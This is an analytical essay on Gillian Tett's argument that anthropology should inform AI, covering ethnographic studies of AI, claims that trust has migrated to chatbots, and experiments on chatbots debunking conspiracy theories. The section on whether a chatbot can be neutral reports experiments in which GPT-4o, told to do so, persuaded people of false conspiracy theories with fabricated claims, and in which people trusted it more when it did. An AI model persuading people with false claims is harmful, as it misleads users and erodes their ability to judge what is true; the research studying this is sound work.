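According to Newnham College's *The Margaret Anstee Centre Annual Lecture 2024* (2024), Tett said that Microsoft "is now the second biggest global employer of anthropologists". She took this as a sign that some human understanding is going into new technology.

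The claim that Microsoft is the second-largest employer of anthropologists predates the lecture and has never had much evidence behind it. An earlier Business Insider article said Microsoft was "reportedly" the second-largest. Marketplace (2018) said only that it was among the largest, and Tett wrote "one of the biggest" in the book. A ranking needs a headcount for each employer and a rule about who counts, since someone with an anthropology doctorate may have the job title of designer or researcher. Actual numbers are scarce. A 2004 blog post, *Microsoft hires five anthropologists*, reported that the company had hired five full-time to study how small businesses work. Microsoft does employ anthropologists, including Mary Gray, who studies ghost workers, but its ranking is unverified. Even a correct figure would be a poor measure of their influence, as Intel's history shows.

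The prospects for graduates are just as unclear. In July 2021, a month after the book came out in Britain, the University of Western Australia announced that it would discontinue anthropology. Gamwell and Surles cite a 2025 chart of American graduates that lists anthropology, computer science and physics among the degrees with notable unemployment.

Some now argue, however, that AI makes anthropology a better choice of degree. Pearson (2026), in *How Anthropology Might Help Us Survive the AI Apocalypse*, describes the case made by Alec Litowitz, an investor who studied mathematics and anthropology. Litowitz thinks AI has turned most of what students learn at college into a commodity, so they should study subjects that help them understand people and adapt to change. He credits anthropology with his success in betting on company mergers. One very rich investor's experience is weak evidence,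 particularly since he also has a mathematics degree. Fortune (2026) reports that Jaime Teevan, Microsoft's chief scientist, makes a broader case for the critical thinking that a liberal arts education develops. Heffernan's point applies here too, because Teevan's argument also supports studying history or philosophy.

Pearson, who teaches anthropology, thinks the commercial argument misses what the subject is for, though he does not reject it. He values "slow time", the months of sitting, listening and asking that no machine can shorten, because it puts students in the world with other people, whether or not it gives them an advantage in the market. Tett also defends slowness, but usually for what it helps decision-makers notice.

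### How anthropologists study AI

Tett mostly asks what anthropology can add to AI. Anthropologists who specialise in AI more often study the technology itself, as something people in particular places have made and given meaning to. Cearns (2026) surveys this work in *Artificial intelligence*, an entry in the *Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology*.

One of Cearns's cases is a British local authority that used machine learning to predict which children were at risk. The software combined data on parents from several public agencies, including signs of mental illness or money trouble, and gave each child a risk profile. Staff disagreed about whether the profiles should inform or replace social workers' decisions. An adviser following Tett's method would probably ask what was missing from the data about these families. Cearns compares the system to divination, because in both a specialist reads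 patterns that others cannot inspect and turns uncertainty into an answer firm enough to act on. Her comparison raises the question of why officials trust the answer, which would remain even if the data were complete.

The anthropologists Cearns surveys also pay more attention to power than Tett does. They study the low-paid workers who label data, welfare systems that wrongly cut people off, and facial recognition that misidentifies Black people more often. They study people who use data for their own ends as well, such as the activists in Argentina who built a database of violence against women because the state had failed to act. Tett's interest in ghost workers overlaps with this research, but she usually writes for executives, while they often write for the people these systems affect.

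Cearns's entry also raises a difficulty for Tett's slogan. Cearns treats intelligence as an idea with a history, which colonial rulers and eugenicists used to rank people and which still favours abstract reasoning over manual skill. Tett offers anthropology as a second "intelligence" and largely accepts the word's usual meaning, though an anthropologist trying to make the familiar strange might have begun by questioning it.

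Some newer work is closer to Tett's concern with designers' blind spots. In *Anthropology for AI*, Schmer-Galunder argues that alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values, is a social problem. Engineers assume that people are rational individuals maximising their own benefit, and that a system can infer their values from their behaviour. Schmer-Galunder replies that this is one culture's picture of a person, and that behaviour means little without its context. In *Language machines*, Lamoureaux, Castelle and Weichselbraun (2026) call on linguistic anthropologists to re-examine their own assumptions, now that machines produce human-like language without relying on rules of grammar.

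Business anthropologists, whom Tett's book celebrates, disagree about what AI means for them. The nine essays that Artz and Gamwell introduce range from enthusiasm to alarm. Some contributors think AI may already be doing part of their job, while others think what it does only superficially resembles their work. Autumn McDonald, who writes about market research, argues that firms are adopting AI interviewers and simulated respondents faster than the evidence justifies, and that good data from real people will become more valuable as a result.

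## How Tett has applied the idea to AI since the book

In 2021 Tett argued that AI needs anthropology to correct it. By 2025 she was arguing that chatbots might help people talk when they distrust one another, and using anthropology to explain why people might accept that help.

Tett first took her slogan to anthropologists in *Why a world drowning in AI needs a second type of AI*, her 2022 plenary talk for the Royal Anthropological Institute. She said that a growing number of policymakers and corporate leaders appreciated the social side of technology, and asked whether anthropologists would take up the challenge.

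In her May 2024 lecture in Cambridge, Tett worried that a small, homogeneous group in the technology sector was developing the new AI tools, according to Newnham College. She said the same problem had done great damage in finance, where risk managers now look at cultural factors as well as financial ones.

In the lecture, Tett also cited the Edelman Trust Barometer, an annual survey by a public relations firm, as evidence that younger people trust their peers, including online communities, more than experts, mainstream media or institutions. She calls this mindset "Generation Playlist", because people now expect to choose how they eat and work much as they choose songs, guided by other people's comments and reviews. She thought the change was mostly beneficial.

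In December 2024 Tett wrote a *Financial Times* column about what the "A" in AI should stand for. In July 2025 she suggested "augmented" or "accelerated", because "artificial intelligence" sounds like something imposed from above, while "augmented intelligence" suggests a tool that people use for their own purposes. The new name describes a hope more than a fact, since it gives no more say to an employee whose manager makes her use a chatbot.

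She returned to finance in *How can we tackle AI's financial risks?*, a Straits Times column from the week of the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026. She wrote that some investors feared the AI stock bubble would burst or data-centre debt would default, but many people at the assembly asked whether attackers would use AI against financial markets and other infrastructure. The column draws much less on anthropology than her argument about trust does.

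### Where trust is supposed to have gone

Tett wrote "AI and the Trust Revolution" for *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 with Yasmin Green, the chief executive of Google's Jigsaw. That July, they explained their argument in a PBS television interview, *AI and the Trust Revolution* (2025). OxTalks lists a lecture by Tett on the same theme in Oxford that November.

Green thinks trust has "migrated" in stages, and both she and Tett reject the common view that it has simply evaporated. In her account, people in small societies relied on horizontal trust, in those they knew face to face. When societies grew too large for that, people also had to rely on vertical trust, in leaders and institutions. The internet then made distributed trust possible, so people would get into a stranger's car through Uber or rent a stranger's home through Airbnb. Green believes chatbots are opening a further stage, because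 they talk back, are available at any hour, and are private and personalised.

The account of the first three stages predates Green and Tett. Rachel Botsman, who writes about trust, had already told Time that trust, like energy, changes form instead of disappearing, and that it was shifting from institutional to distributed trust. Green and Tett add the chatbot to this account. Tett also adds an anthropologist's idea of culture, which she compares to a slow river that new streams keep joining rather than a sealed Tupperware box. On this view, older kinds of trust continue alongside newer ones.

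Tett describes four possible roles for AI, which she calls the four Ms. As a master, it tells people what to do, which is how she thinks people have usually imagined it. As a mate, it is part of the group. As a mirror, it shows users themselves, and as a moderator, it helps people talk with each other. She is most interested in the moderator because she wants to know whether AI can make it easier for people to trust each other. The list is useful because evidence about one role may not apply to another; for example, someone who enjoys a chatbot's company may not want it to run a public meeting.

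Distributed trust is the weak point in Tett's argument. A passenger who gets into a stranger's Uber relies on the company to have checked the driver, recorded the trip and handled the payment. That looks much like trust in an institution, and the same may be true of trust in a chatbot. In *AI and Trust*, Schneier (2025) makes the related argument that people regularly confuse interpersonal trust with social trust, which is about reliability and predictability in society. He expects AI to increase this confusion and the corporations that control AI to take advantage of it. In Tett's terms, people can feel that a chatbot is a mate even though its owner has the powers of a master.

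Survey figures also cast doubt on the claim that trust has moved from institutions to strangers. James Paterson gives much the same account as Green and Tett in the Lowy Institute's *Turning AI against conspiracy theorists*, but he reports that the share of American adults who say "most people can be trusted" fell from 46 per cent in 1972 to 34 per cent. If trust had simply moved to strangers, that share should have risen. Americans may trust strangers less in general but still trust those a platform has vetted, in which case they are largely trusting the platform.

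### What 35 young Americans did online

Green told PBS that young people follow individual journalists and influencers more than news organisations, and believe people who look and sound like them. She said authenticity now often wins where authority used to. Jigsaw had helped produce research that suggested the same. *Practicing Information Sensibility* (Hassoun, Beacock and colleagues, 2023) studied 35 Americans aged 13 to 24 in the spring of 2022. Of its six researchers, Beth Goldberg worked at Jigsaw and three others worked at Google.

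The researchers first held 90-minute video interviews, mostly with pairs of friends, siblings or partners, who shared their screens while they looked things up. The participants then kept diaries of screenshots, voice recordings and notes for a week, after which the researchers interviewed each of them alone. The researchers compared what people said with what they did, as Tett recommends. But they worked remotely and spent about five hours with each person, so the study was short, commercial-style ethnography, very different from a year of fieldwork in a Tajik village.

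Participants mostly came across information without searching for it, and they wanted to know what people like them thought of it. They read the comments to see whether a post was true. They preferred first-hand accounts to credentials, let a trusted person do their research, and stopped looking once they had enough for their purpose. One pair investigated a rumour that the singer Katy Perry had killed a nun. They found no definitive answer from major news organisations, so they went to TikTok and decided the story must be false because Perry's fans had not mentioned it. A young woman told the researchers that she looked up news mostly to win arguments with her father.

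Hassoun and colleagues set out to ask how well young people check facts, and through ethnography they found that many participants did not have the motive this question assumed. The Katy Perry pair would have looked like poor researchers on a test of fact-checking skills, and the test would not have shown that they were consulting the people they considered experts.

The study cannot show how common these habits are because, as Hassoun and colleagues state, its sample is not representative. They deliberately included 16 users of alternative platforms such as 4chan and Gab, and they asked the first half of the participants to invite the rest. The study also cannot show that young people differ from their elders, as Tett told PBS they do, because it included no older people for comparison. Some details suggest continuity between generations. Several participants relied on a parent or an uncle,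 which is a very old form of horizontal trust, and one believed the psychologist Jordan Peterson because he was "very well-read", a traditional reason for trusting an expert.

It also provides no direct evidence about trust in AI, since the interviews took place before ChatGPT existed and dealt with search engines and social media. But it suggests a reason not to treat use as proof of trust. Participants often used information they had not verified because it was convenient and good enough for what they wanted. People may use chatbots the same way. A student who asks one for a summary may believe it, or may not care much whether it is right.

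Edelman's *The AI Trust Imperative* reports that 63 per cent of Americans trust technology companies, down from 73 per cent a decade earlier. Paterson thinks people can distrust the AI industry and still find its chatbots less judgemental and more supportive than other people. That is plausible, but people can find a chatbot pleasant without relying on it. Green herself defines trust as belief in something's reliability, so a better test would be whether people check a chatbot's answer before acting on it, particularly when a mistake would matter.

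### Arguing with a chatbot

Green's main evidence that chatbots can do some good is an experiment on conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, 2024) recruited people who believed one. Some discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, which replied with evidence against their particular version of the theory. The others talked to the model about something unrelated. The first group's average belief in the theory, rated from 0 to 100, fell by about 20 per cent, and the effect was still there two months later. The figure measures strength of belief, so it does not mean that a fifth of them gave the theory up.

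*Science*, which had published the experiment, issued a warning about it in June 2026. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. That September, Costello and colleagues released corrected data covering 2,044 believers, which still showed the lasting 20 per cent fall. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says that he and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

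Chatbots can also reduce belief in conspiracy theories that have only just appeared. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes experiments in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. People who argued with a chatbot believed less in conspiracies about the event afterward than people who discussed something irrelevant or read a fact sheet. One to two months later, the evidence of an effect on other conspiracy beliefs was mixed.

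The effect is therefore well supported, but Green's explanation is more doubtful. She told PBS that people suspect experts and institutions of having an agenda, while participants felt the chatbot was neutral and a safe space. If that were the main reason, the effect should depend on people knowing they are talking to a machine. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the effect held even when participants thought the AI was human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots succeed on health conspiracies despite being perceived as AI, not because of it. Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024) reports that the original experiment worked even on people who strongly distrust AI.

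Chatbots seem to persuade through the content of their arguments. *Just the Facts* (2026) varied the instructions given to the AI, and the only change that made it much less effective was telling it to persuade without factual evidence and arguments. Belief fell further when the AI argued from facts, and this mattered more than rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy. A chatbot can answer a believer's exact reasons at length, which few relatives have the knowledge or patience to do. So the experiments show that chatbots can persuade, but are poor evidence that trust has shifted to chatbots.

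The experiments, in which facts changed people's minds, are also in some tension with the study of young Americans. One participant, whom Hassoun and colleagues call Kelly, had begun to get into a neo-Nazi movement. People online tried to debunk Kelly's reasoning, which only strengthened Kelly's sense of opposition. A friend helped without arguing at all, by inviting Kelly to play Dungeons & Dragons, and the other players became the community Kelly had been looking for.

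The two findings may be compatible, since joining a movement involves more than believing a claim. Hassoun and colleagues also found that young people were afraid of being wrong in front of others. A conversation with a chatbot has no audience, so a person can back down without embarrassment. If that privacy is what helps, Green was right to mention it, and neutrality may matter less than she thinks.

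### Whether a chatbot can be neutral

If facts and arguments persuade people, false ones might too. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers told a chatbot to argue for or against it. Nine in ten of the theories were false. For the three experiments that used OpenAI's GPT-4o, the table gives the average change in belief, in points out of 100, and the share of the chatbot's checkable claims that were plainly false.

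| Version of GPT-4o | Change when it argued against | Change when it argued for | False claims, against | False claims, for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 | 11.8% | 26.5% |
| Standard | −12.9 | +11.9 | 4.5% | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 | +4.6 | 4.0% | 5.9% |

The chatbot was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at countering them, and OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference. In the first experiment, participants rated the chatbot about equally unbiased whichever side it took. When it promoted the theory, they thought its arguments were stronger and their trust in AI rose more. People's feeling that a chatbot is neutral is therefore no evidence that it is, and the quotations from grateful participants that impressed Green cannot prove it either.

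Some of the results are more reassuring. Belief moved by 40 points or more in 16 per cent of participants when the chatbot argued against a conspiracy theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for one. When a second chatbot later corrected the false claims, belief dropped below where it had started. Telling the model to be accurate removed about two-thirds of its power to mislead but little of its power to correct. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories. But these protections depend on what a company builds and what an operator tells the model to do, so a user who relies on them is back to vertical trust, meaning trust in an institution.

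In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued for the consensus view among academic economists and was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. This gives Green's explanation some support. It also gives companies a reason to make their chatbots seem neutral, whether or not they are.

Tett's own claim is cautious. She told PBS that bots "may be more neutral in a world of human tribalism than we realize". This is reasonable in one sense, because a chatbot helping two neighbours with a quarrel is not related to either of them and has no reputation in the neighbourhood to protect. But a chatbot can take no side in a quarrel and still have leanings, as the models' individualist answers about marriage show.

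### The town hall in Bowling Green

Bowling Green, Kentucky, is Green's example of AI as a moderator. She told PBS that the area expects to double in size over the next 20 years, and that Doug Gorman, its judge executive (roughly a mayor), wanted residents to help plan for the growth. Ordinary town halls there had drawn eight or nine people. About 8,000 of some 100,000 residents took part in an online one that Jigsaw helped run. They made thousands of proposals and expressed a million opinions, and AI helped Gorman make sense of them. Participants agreed almost universally on more than half of the proposals.

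Such a result would matter given Tett's account of social media. Twitter's founders told her they had imagined a kind of bar where everyone mixed, but as the site grew, its users sorted themselves into tribes. Offline, geography, work and family limit people's choice of company, while online they can "pick and mix". A moderator that collects views from a whole town might counter this sorting. But a personalised chatbot could make it worse, and Green lists personalisation among the reasons people trust chatbots.

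The numbers show that far more people will take part in a consultation when it is easy, but they are weaker evidence of agreement or trust. A million opinions from 8,000 people is about 125 each, which suggests quick reactions more than long deliberation. The participants chose to join, and the other 92 per cent of residents may want different things. People also agree readily on proposals considered one at a time, but agreement is harder when a new park and a new road need the same money. Tett herself says the noise of online debate makes it difficult to discuss trade-offs.

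The project also doesn't show that residents trust AI. They gave their views to a local government, and AI helped to sort those views. Residents might have taken part just as willingly if clerks had done the sorting, though it would have taken much longer. Testing whether the exercise built trust would require surveying residents about their neighbours and officials before and after it, and comparing the results with those from a similar town that held ordinary meetings.

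Green is also describing her own unit's work. Google, Jigsaw's parent company, sells AI and gains if the public sees chatbots as neutral helpers, and Green's co-author is a journalist who has praised Jigsaw's research since 2021. These ties do not make the account wrong, and both writers say openly that AI brings dangers. But Tett's method is to ask what insiders have stopped noticing, and someone from outside Google should ask the people of Bowling Green that question.

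Jigsaw also supports academics who use AI for what Green calls "social language translation", in which a model restates one person's view in terms of the other person's values. This comes closest to Tett's original idea, since it tries to make a stranger's opinion familiar. The model would also have to interpret what each side really means, as an ethnographer does. An ethnographer can go back and ask people whether she has understood them, and these translations would need the same check from both sides.
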